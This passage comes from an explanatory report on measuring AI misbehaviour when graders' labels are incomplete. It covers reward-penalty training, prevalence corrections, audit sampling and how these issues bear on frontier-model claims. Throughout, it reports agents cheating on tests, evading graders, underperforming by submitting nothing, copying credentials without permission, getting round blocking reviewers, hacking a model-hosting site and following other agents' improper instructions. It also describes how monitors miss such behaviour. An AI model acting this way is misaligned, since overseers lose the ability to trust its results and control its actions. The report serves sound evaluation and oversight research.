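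### When the grader also trains the model

So far, the agents have behaved the same way whatever the grader concluded. This changes if developers use the grader's output to train the model. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\psi$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the grader's score for cheating, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training now favours any behaviour that earns a high reward and a low score, which includes both honest work and cheating that the grader fails to recognise. The grader learned from the model's old behaviour, and its accuracy on that behaviour may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the new behaviour.

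When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without a penalty for cheating, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions on new problems were cheats. A strong penalty from a grader that reads the model's internal states cut this to between 1% and 5%, and raised the share of all attempts that passed honestly from 5–8% to 27–32%. When the penalty came from a grader based on word frequencies, cheating fell at first but later rose to 46% of the passing solutions in training. That grader's AUROC on the model's own passing solutions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14.

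A team that relied on the word-frequency grader alone would have seen low scores and concluded that the cheating had stopped. An internal-state grader that was not used in this training run still flagged 96% of the shortcuts, so a grader kept out of training can reveal the problem. Another file-based grader, which used 22 fixed features, remained accurate, with an AUROC of 0.98 over the same number of training steps. All these runs were short and used one small model, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it would occur when training a frontier model.

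Incomplete labels can also reduce the number of honest solutions, even when cheating stays rare. Jiang and colleagues trained the honesty-question grader separately on the original and corrected labels, then used each version as a penalty with $\lambda = 10$. Late in training, cheating was below 1% of passing solutions with either version, but honest passes were 6.2% of attempts with the original labels and 26.2% with the corrected ones. Individual runs varied a lot.

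With the original labels, the model increasingly submitted no program. The grader gave honest solutions an average score of about 0.2, and multiplying by 10 turned this into a penalty of about 2, twice the reward for passing the tests. A program that failed without looking suspicious earned about 0, so submitting nothing earned more than an honest solution. The cheating rate stayed low throughout, and only the count of honest solutions revealed the problem.

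## Estimating how much the labels miss

A team that has added timer tampering to its grader still doesn't know how much misbehaviour the grader misses. Some flags are wrong and some cases go unflagged, so the share of transcripts flagged differs from the prevalence, which is the true share in which a behaviour occurs. A standard correction relies on a recall figure that normally covers only known categories. A better estimate requires either having people read some of the transcripts that the grader cleared, or making an assumption about how unseen behaviour differs from everything else.

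### Correcting the flagged rate for known errors

Rogan and Gladen (1978) devised the correction for medical screening in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Let $\theta$ be the prevalence, $r$ the grader's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The flagged share $p$ includes the true cases that the grader catches and the harmless transcripts that it wrongly flags:

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

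Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for a language model that judges other models' answers. To use it, a team measures $r$ and $f$ on a calibration set of human-labelled transcripts.

Suppose a grader flags 2,950 of 100,000 transcripts, and the calibration set gives a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The corrected prevalence is $(0.0295 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01) = 0.0219$, or about 2,190 transcripts.

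When a behaviour is rare, the estimate of how often it occurs depends heavily on the classifier's false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether pairs of points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. Correcting for those error rates reduces a raw rate of 10% to 8.1%. The researchers set the estimate to zero for any raw rate below 3.2%, because false matches alone could account for it. But with only 94 pairs to measure it on, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. Measuring misbehaviour that occurs in one transcript per 1,000 would require far more labelled examples to estimate the error rates.

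*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, one of the two error rates used for the correction was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

### When some of the misbehaviour has no label

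More calibration labels would fix that problem, but not the one that unseen categories cause. In the example with 2,950 flags, the 90% recall came from known categories. Suppose that 3,000 of the 100,000 transcripts actually contain reward hacking, and that 30% of these cases belong to unseen categories, of which the grader catches only 10%. It then catches 1,890 of the 2,100 known cases and 90 of the 900 unseen ones. Its true recall is

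$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

It also wrongly flags 1% of the 97,000 harmless transcripts, which brings the total to 2,950 flags. The correction assumes a recall of 0.9 and returns 2.19%, about 27% below the true 3%. The size of the error depends on the share of misbehaviour that is unseen, which the team doesn't know:

| Unseen share of misbehaviour | True recall | Corrected rate when the truth is 3% |
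|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 3.00% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 2.73% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 2.19% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.65% |

In this example the raw rate, 2.95%, happens to be closer to the truth than the corrected rate because the 970 false alarms nearly offset the 1,020 missed cases. Real graders' errors can also offset each other. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

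The team couldn't detect the problem from a confidence interval either. If it calibrated its grader on 1,000 known cases and 10,000 harmless transcripts, the 95% interval around 2.19% would run from about 1.9% to 2.4%, which excludes the true rate. Roughly three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so extra labels on harmless transcripts would narrow the interval most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adapting the mix of calibration labels to narrow the interval.

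Reusing a calibration set on new data assumes that the judge's answer depends only on whether a case is truly positive, not, for instance, on which model produced it (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). A grader that catches 90% of known reward hacks and 10% of unseen ones breaks this assumption, because its answer also depends on the kind of hack.

The same assumption can fail without any new category. Hu and colleagues had people label 1,250 prompts and the responses to them for four kinds of harm, which gives 5,000 decisions on prompts and 5,000 on responses. They didn't apply the correction, but their counts show what would happen if a team measured the grader's error rates on prompts and used them to correct its rates on responses:

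| Harmful share of response decisions | Grader on GPT-5 | Grader on DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Corrected with error rates from prompts | 2.2% | −3.6% |
| Human labels | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The rate is negative because the DeepSeek grader wrongly flagged about 5.3% of harmless decisions on prompts, more than the 2.4% of all decisions it flagged on responses. The team can tell from a negative rate that something is wrong, but the 2.2% figure looks reasonable even though it is a quarter too low.

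### Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts

The obvious remedy is to look at what the grader cleared. An audit sample is a random sample of the transcripts that the grader did not flag, which people review anyway. Suppose the grader flags 2,000 of a million transcripts and clears 998,000. People read 5,000 of the cleared ones and find two in which the agent does something nobody has named, such as copying hidden answers from a log file. The estimated total is

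$$\frac{2}{5{,}000} \times 998{,}000 \approx 400$$

With only two cases, the exact binomial 95% interval is wide, at roughly 50 to 1,440. Its upper end is the total at which a sample of 5,000 would contain two or fewer cases only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the total at which the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. The common formula that adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors is unsuitable here because it would put the lower end below zero.

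The audit also gives an estimate of recall that includes unnamed behaviour. Suppose people confirm 1,200 of the 2,000 flags, and the sample contains no other missed misbehaviour. The grader has then caught about 1,200 of 1,600 cases, or 75%. If it had missed 50 cases instead of 400, recall would be 96%, and if it had missed 1,440, recall would be 45%.

If people had found no cases in the 5,000 transcripts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate would still be about $3/5{,}000$, which allows about 600 cases among the unflagged transcripts. When each transcript has probability $x$ of containing the behaviour, the chance of finding none is $(1-x)^{5000}$, which is 5% at $x \approx 3/5{,}000$. More generally, the limit after finding none in $n$ transcripts is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

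Most audits are too small to find very rare behaviour. If only ten of the 998,000 transcripts contained the log-file trick, people would have to read about 26% of the full set to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A team could concentrate its reading on transcripts with high rejection scores. Suppose it reads 2,500 of the 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts and 2,500 of the other 988,000. Each case found in the high-scoring group then counts as 4 in the estimated total, and each case found in the rest counts as about 395. This finds more cases if the score works. But if the second group of 2,500 contains no cases, the upper limit from the rule of three is nearly 1,200 cases among the other 988,000, which is worse than the limit from a plain random sample. The choice depends on whether the team mainly wants to find examples or to put an upper limit on how many it has missed.

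### Whether the reviewer can recognise the behaviour

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every case the grader missed. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the estimate of 400 should be 800. If the reviewer notices none, every audit will find nothing, and the limit of 600 will apply only to other behaviours the reviewer would have noticed.

Using a language model as the reviewer can save time, but it may miss the same behaviour that the grader misses. For example, an audit that used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with either of Kezendirane's prompts would have missed all the padding episodes.

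False positives also matter, because each harmless transcript that a reviewer wrongly counts as a case adds about 200 to the total, so a second person should check every find. Reviewers also shouldn't know what the grader decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people's labels towards it. Mixing some flagged transcripts into the pile would help to hide the grader's verdict.

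A team can estimate reviewers' recall by planting cases, for example by adding 20 examples of a behaviour the reviewers haven't been told about and counting how many they report. This detects careless reading, but it can only test behaviours that someone has already recognised.

Another method uses two reviewers who read the same transcripts separately. If one finds 10 cases, the other finds 8, and 5 of those are the same cases, the estimated total is $10 \times 8 / 5 = 16$. Together they have found 13 cases, which leaves about 3 that both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, but both will tend to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, so the estimate is probably too low.

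### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a sample of this kind. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this screen for further review. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to review. OpenAI takes the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

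A 5% sample of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts would contain 49,900, many more than the audit above. If 20 of them were cases, the estimated total would again be 400, but the interval would shrink to roughly 240 to 620. A behaviour with ten cases in the unflagged traffic would still have a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample. It would need 59 cases to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

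The next reviewer at OpenAI is an AI model, because people could hardly read 5% of such traffic. The sample can therefore reveal what the probes miss only when the model flags it, unless people also read some of the transcripts that the model clears. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that the company's measurements from training and deployment depend on which failures its monitors can detect, and that rare failures may take long observation to find.

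### Combining human labels with the grader's results

An audit covers only the unflagged transcripts. A team can also have people label a random sample of all the transcripts, then use the grader's results on the rest to make the estimate more precise. One such method, PPI++ (the letters stand for prediction-powered inference), uses the formula

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{all} - p_{sample})$$

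where $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the sample that people label as misbehaviour, $p_{sample}$ is the share of it that the grader flags, and $p_{all}$ is the share that the grader flags across all the transcripts. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the grader agrees with people.

Suppose people find reward hacking in 3.2% of 5,000 random transcripts. The grader flags 3.10% of the same transcripts but 2.95% of the full 100,000. The sample probably contains slightly more reward hacking than the full set, so the estimate should be slightly lower than 3.2%. With the error rates from the earlier example, $\lambda$ is about 0.66, and the estimate is $3.2 - 0.66 \times 0.15 = 3.1\%$.

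This method handles unseen categories much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it starts from human labels on ordinary traffic. A case of timer tampering in the sample counts if a person recognises it, whatever the grader's output. When the grader is poor, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the rate in the human labels. The main disadvantage is the amount of human labelling required, since 5,000 random transcripts contain only about five cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000.

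Fiedler tested both methods on a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge results | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
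| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with one shared calibration set gave a much worse result than the raw one, with the wrong winner and apparent confidence. This happened because the judge was far better at evaluating Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Youden's J ($r - f$), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by J, so the error from any mismatch grows as J shrinks. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

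Unseen categories can produce the same reversal even when J appears high. Suppose one model engages in reward hacking in 3% of transcripts, with 10% of those cases in unseen categories, and its successor does so in 4%, with 50% in unseen categories. If the grader has the same error rates as before, the corrected rates are 2.7% and 2.2%, so the worse model appears safer. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models, but if the calibration set contained only known categories, J would be 0.89 for both and the check would not reveal the problem.

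Intervals for such rates should also allow for transcripts that resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a cluster bootstrap, a method that repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. For a grader of coding agents, it would work as follows:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keep all the transcripts of each drawn task together.
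2. Calculate the flagged rate in this new set.
3. Draw new values for recall and the false-positive rate, to reflect the limited size of the calibration set.
4. Apply the correction, then repeat all the steps 10,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole tasks matters because 50 agents may all cheat on one badly designed task, and counting them as 50 independent cases would make the interval too narrow. Fiedler wants reports to state whether a rate is corrected, how the calibration worked, what uncertainty the interval covers and how good the judge is. For a grader of agent behaviour, it would make sense to also state which categories the calibration cases came from.

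### Categories seen only once

Audits estimate how many cases the grader misses. A team may also want to know how likely the next case is to belong to a category it has never seen. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gave an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing. If a team has $n$ confirmed cases, and $n_1$ categories contain exactly one case each, the probability that the next case belongs to a new category is about

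$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose a team has 200 confirmed cases of reward hacking: 120 of test editing, 50 of hard-coding, 20 of timer tampering, 4 of log reading, and 6 tricks seen once each. The estimate is $6/200$, or 3%.

The reasoning resembles a held-out test. If the team set aside one of the 200 cases and looked at the other 199, the case would seem new only if it was the sole example of its category. This is true of 6 of the 200. A collection is therefore probably far from complete if many of its categories have only one case, and may be nearly complete if every category has dozens.

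The 3% is a share of future cases, not a number of missing categories. It could represent one moderately common trick or hundreds of very rare ones. It also depends on how the team draws its categories. If the team puts the six one-off tricks into a single "other" category, $n_1$ falls to zero, and so does the estimate. If it splits test editing into fine subcategories, some may contain only one case, which would raise the estimate even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

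A more serious limitation is that the 200 cases include only what graders, users and engineers noticed. Suppose a fifth of all reward hacking belongs to categories that none of them can detect. The 3% then applies only to the other four-fifths, and the true probability that the next case is new to the team is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.03$, or about 22%. More cases from the same sources would not reveal this, so at least some cases should come from an audit sample.

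The estimate also assumes that the next case comes from the same mixture of behaviours as the previous ones. A new model breaks this assumption. Calculator hacking appeared in ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.1, so even a complete record of earlier models' misbehaviour could not have predicted how common it would be. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A team should therefore restart the count with each new model instead of adding its cases to the old total.

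### Treating unflagged transcripts as unlabelled

A team training a grader usually treats every transcript without a violation label as harmless. Learning from positive and unlabelled data drops this assumption. The team has some confirmed cases, called positives, and many unlabelled transcripts that may or may not contain misbehaviour.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start by training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a transcript has a label. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted probability for transcript $x$. They then assume that people label every true case with the same probability $c$, whatever it looks like. In that case

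$$g(x) = c \times P(\text{misbehaviour} \mid x)$$

so dividing $g(x)$ by $c$ gives the probability that the team actually wants. To estimate $c$, they average $g(x)$ over some labelled cases held back from training. This works if those cases are clear enough that the probability of misbehaviour is close to 1.

Suppose a team has 300 labelled cases of reward hacking, and $g(x)$ averages 0.25 on held-out cases from that set. The labels therefore cover about a quarter of all cases, and the total is $300/0.25 = 1{,}200$, of which 900 are unlabelled. A new transcript with $g(x) = 0.2$ has a $0.2/0.25 = 80\%$ probability of containing reward hacking. Elkan and Noto used their approach to find protein records that were missing from a specialised biology database.

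The method can calculate the unlabelled share because it assumes that every harmful case has the same chance of being labelled, but an unseen category violates this assumption. Nobody has labelled any timer tampering, so its chance of a label is zero, not 0.25. If the data also contain 500 timer-tampering cases that look nothing like the labelled cases, the classifier gives them a $g(x)$ near zero and the method counts them as harmless. The estimated total stays at 1,200, although the true total is 1,700.

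The method is therefore useful for finding more cases of known categories when people have labelled only some of those cases. The total would include unseen categories only if the labelled cases came from a random sample of all misbehaviour, which requires a reviewer who can recognise it.

### Estimating a new category from what is left over

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) covers the case where a team has labelled examples of the known categories from an earlier period and unlabelled transcripts from a later one. Between the two periods, the known categories may become more or less common, and one new category may appear, which can be a mixture of several behaviours. The method estimates what share of the later transcripts belongs to each known category and assigns the remainder to the new one.

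The method requires that transcripts within each known category look the same in both periods. Hard-coding may become twice as common, but the average hard-coding transcript must not change. Each known category also needs some feature that the new behaviour does not share. Otherwise, the method could not distinguish an increase in the known category from the appearance of the new behaviour.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the calculation. The labelled data contain one such feature for each category, and the team counts how many of 10,000 new transcripts have it:

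| Category | Distinguishing feature | Share of the category with the feature | New transcripts with the feature | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Changes only documentation | 30% | 2,700 | 9,000 |
| Hard-codes answers | Contains a full list of expected answers | 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Edits tests | Deletes a check | 40% | 80 | 200 |

The known categories account for 9,600 transcripts, which leaves 400, or 4%, for behaviour outside the label set. This estimate doesn't require anyone to define that behaviour or read new transcripts. Garg and colleagues use a trained classifier to find suitable regions of the data instead of picking features by hand.

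The result is very sensitive to small changes because it is the difference between two large numbers. If only 29% of harmless transcripts in the new period change nothing but documentation, the correct estimate for harmless work is about 9,310, which leaves 90 transcripts instead of 400. With 28%, the known categories would add up to more than 10,000. A new model with slightly different habits could easily cause a shift of this size.

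This method therefore can't easily measure rare misbehaviour, because ordinary changes in harmless work would hide it. It seems better suited to detecting a large change in the traffic. If 4% of transcripts suddenly don't fit the known categories, the team can read some of them to find out whether the agents have started to misbehave or have been given a new kind of task.

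## What incomplete labels do to judgements about frontier models

Developers and outside testers rely on graders when they make public claims about frontier models, the most capable ones available. The claim may be a length of time, a rate or the words "not observed", and most readers never look at the list of categories the grader used. A category missing from that list can inflate an estimate of what a model can do, lead a company to report a behaviour as absent when it occurred, or make a new model look better than an old one.

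### One model, three time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that June. Sol cheated on the software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up, at least as far as METR could detect. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those runs:

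| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

To see how one category can have so much influence, suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths and cheats more as the tasks get longer.

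| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Failures | Success rate if cheats fail | If discarded | If cheats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Interpolated on a logarithmic scale, it is about 10 hours if the team counts cheats as failures and about 28 hours if the team discards them. If the team counts them as successes, the rate never falls to 50%, so any estimate requires extending the curve past the longest task.

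The data don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated, so each way of handling the run relies on an assumption. Scoring the run as a failure assumes that the model would have failed, which is too harsh if it took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Scoring it as a success assumes that the model would have succeeded. Discarding the run assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks it can't do.

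METR does not call any of its three values a robust measurement. The estimate depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and the highest value is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The interval around the 71-hour estimate is very wide because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

Whether cheats count as successes also affects how Sol compares with other models. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the cheats counted as successes, its horizon would be more than 20 times as long as that of Opus 4.6.

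None of the three treatments corrects for cheating that nobody recognised, because all three count those runs as honest successes. In the made-up example, if two of the seven "honest" successes at 4 hours were really an unfamiliar kind of cheat, the success rate there would be 50% and the standard estimate would fall from 10 hours to 4. An over-strict grader would cause the opposite error by marking honest solutions as cheats. So 11.3 hours is not a safe lower or upper limit on Sol's ability.

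METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, and it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but the time horizon therefore contributed little to the judgement it was supposed to inform.

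### What "not observed" can mean

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking read 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning and commands. OpenAI found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, including some that tried to upload files to the public internet. But it reported no real case of sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

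The 99.9% describes coverage, not recall. Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions and flags none for scheming. If it would recognise every case, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3 per million. With the same coverage but a recall of 10%, the limit rises to about 30 per million, and with a recall of zero there is no limit.

OpenAI had some evidence on the monitor's recall, since it had flagged everything that employees reported independently. But employees report what they notice, which is probably the more obvious misbehaviour. Nobody can measure recall on real scheming until some cases have been confirmed.

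OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, shows how a category's definition can contribute to a count of zero. OpenAI rates the misbehaviour of coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 applies only if the monitor classifies an action as part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had not observed its model Sol do anything at level 4, and only synthetic tests of the monitor had triggered that level.

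The same action could belong at either level. In one real case, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine to restart a failed job, without the user's permission. If an agent did this as part of a hidden plan, the monitor would assign level 4 only if it found evidence of the plan. Otherwise, it would count the case as ordinary overreach. The zero at level 4 therefore means that the monitor found no such plan in any transcript, which is useful to know but doesn't show that there was none.

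A zero on one test also says little about the next one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded Sol in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these failure rates at maximum reasoning effort:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted shortcut during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

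All of these tests measure whether Astra respects restrictions. Astra still ignored restrictions in 19% of runs when they took the form of a warning, so someone who saw only the zeros might wrongly conclude that it had stopped. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits six days after release. The card states that the zero for planted shortcuts doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test used only two planted services and unusually hard tasks.

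The Astra card also mentions a behaviour that its rates leave out. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed that its agents communicate with other agents working for the same user in Codex, but none of its measurements of communication between agents captured this. The disclosure is helpful because readers couldn't tell from the rates alone whether OpenAI had measured a behaviour and not found it, or had not measured it.

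A report that a behaviour is absent is more convincing when the behaviour has a name and a working grader. OpenAI simulated ChatGPT conversations with Sol before release and found no calculator hacking. However, the simulation had underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. If it still underestimated the behaviour that badly, a simulation of 100,000 replies would have an 18% chance of showing no cases even if Sol did it as often as GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since changed the simulation, and its median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5 when tested on GPT-5.5, so the result for Sol is probably more reliable than this calculation suggests.

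METR gives another reason why fewer reports may not be good news. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared them. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of reported misbehaviour is therefore easier to interpret if the developer also reports how well its graders detect known cases in the new model.

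### Comparing models when the measurements change

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic for auditing a model's behaviour. Researchers write seed instructions, each describing a scenario, and an auditor model acts out the scenario with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action unprompted. Anthropic designed the scores to help researchers find the most interesting transcripts, but people also use them to compare models. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

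Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. The new ones include collusion between agents and a model that can call on another model with no safety constraints. The announcement concentrates on new and more realistic scenarios, not on new scoring dimensions. But new scenarios can change an unchanged model's score on an old dimension.

Suppose 20 of the 111 older scenarios give a model an opportunity to deceive the user, and it does so in 10 of them, for a deception rate of 10/111, or 9%. If only two of the 70 new scenarios offer such an opportunity and the model deceives the user in one, the rate falls to 11/181, or 6%, even though the model still deceives users half the time when it has the chance. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because the share of scenarios that could elicit a given behaviour is largely arbitrary.

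For this reason, Anthropic ran every model in its January comparison, including older ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the full new set of scenarios. Differences between models therefore can't come from one model having had an easier set. Two auditors each ran the 181 scenarios, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and three judges from different companies scored each transcript.

The release also shows how a change in measurement could be mistaken for better behaviour. Anthropic had made the scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise a test. Among Claude models, signs that they had recognised one fell by a median of 47%. But several models also scored lower for unprompted initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and stood out less, so some models missed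 them. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an old model's published score might have thought the new model was more restrained.

The judges change too. *Petri*, a third-party summary, lists the two auditors and three judges that Anthropic used to test Claude Mythos Preview. All five were newer than those in the January comparison. A Mythos score could therefore differ from a January score because the judges had changed, unless Anthropic also rescored the older models.

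A small table of made-up rates shows how a team can separate a change in the model from a change in the grader:

| | Transcripts from model A | Transcripts from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version 7 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Grader version 8 | 2.8% | 3.0% |

If the team published model A's rate in May using version 7 and model B's in June using version 8, misbehaviour would seem to have risen by half, from 2.0% to 3.0%. When the same version grades both models, the relative rise is only 5% or 7%, depending on the version. If only the grader has changed, regrading the saved transcripts is enough. If the scenarios or tools have also changed, the team has to run the old model again, which may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn it.

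OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 merges the evaluations for hate and harassment and renames "violence" as "gore". It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, and its tables include new results for the older models instead. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in late September, it also added Astra's results on the new versions. The GPT-5.6 card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its published predictions of how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave after release, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

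### When a new model's failures are less familiar

Label sets also cover the failures of older models better than those of the newest, because people add categories after they see a model misbehave. Regrading doesn't remove this bias. OpenAI developed the planted-shortcut test after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The test is a good way to check whether Astra repeats a known failure, but it can't show whether Astra fails in new ways.

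In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol. Both models were given the same tasks, which makes this a much better comparison than two separately published rates. How much worse would the monitor have to be at detecting Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's to explain the whole difference?

For every 100 of these flags that Sol received, Astra received about 47. If all the flags are correct and the monitor catches 90% of Sol's cases, Sol has about 111 cases. Astra would have as many cases only if the monitor caught about 42% of them (47 out of 111).

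Some drop in recall is plausible because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. But a drop from 90% to 42% would be very large, and Astra also did better in the planted-shortcut test, where OpenAI counted attacks. The improvement is therefore probably real, although 53% is an uncertain estimate of its size.

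### Looking beyond the list before a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs, defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A new kind of misbehaviour has no threshold, so it can affect a release decision only if somebody finds it and judges how serious it is.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI audited the simulated ChatGPT conversations for new classes of misaligned behaviour and found none. Williams and colleagues describe this audit, which comes early enough for a discovery to affect the release decision.

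The search covered Sol but not Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the same family. It left out conversations that included images and those from users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. The simulation regenerated only the last reply in each conversation. For coding agents, OpenAI reported severity levels and individual examples, but no separate search for new categories.

Yet new behaviour may be most likely in coding agents, because they can act on other systems for hours. Agents hacked Hugging Face that summer to solve a test question, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An audit of chat replies was unlikely to reveal such behaviour. OpenAI's investigation of the incident then informed tests in the Astra card of whether agents seek each other out and follow each other's instructions. In one test, Sol engaged with a simulated message board in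 84% of runs and followed its improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

For Astra, OpenAI relied more on monitoring the model in use. It required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, restricted access at first, and monitored all use that involved tools, with alerts to people who could stop the work. It also extended monitoring to customers' use of tools. The release decision therefore depends less on having anticipated every problem, since a person can still intervene later. But the monitor is also a grader, so it can raise an alert only about behaviour it classifies as misaligned.

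### Would a single "misaligned or not" label be enough?

A developer could avoid many of these problems by dropping the categories and asking only whether the model did something wrong. The evidence for this approach is decent. OpenAI's level 3 works much like a general label because it depends on what a reasonable user would object to, not on a list of acts. It covered both deleting data and disabling monitoring systems. In simulation, Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

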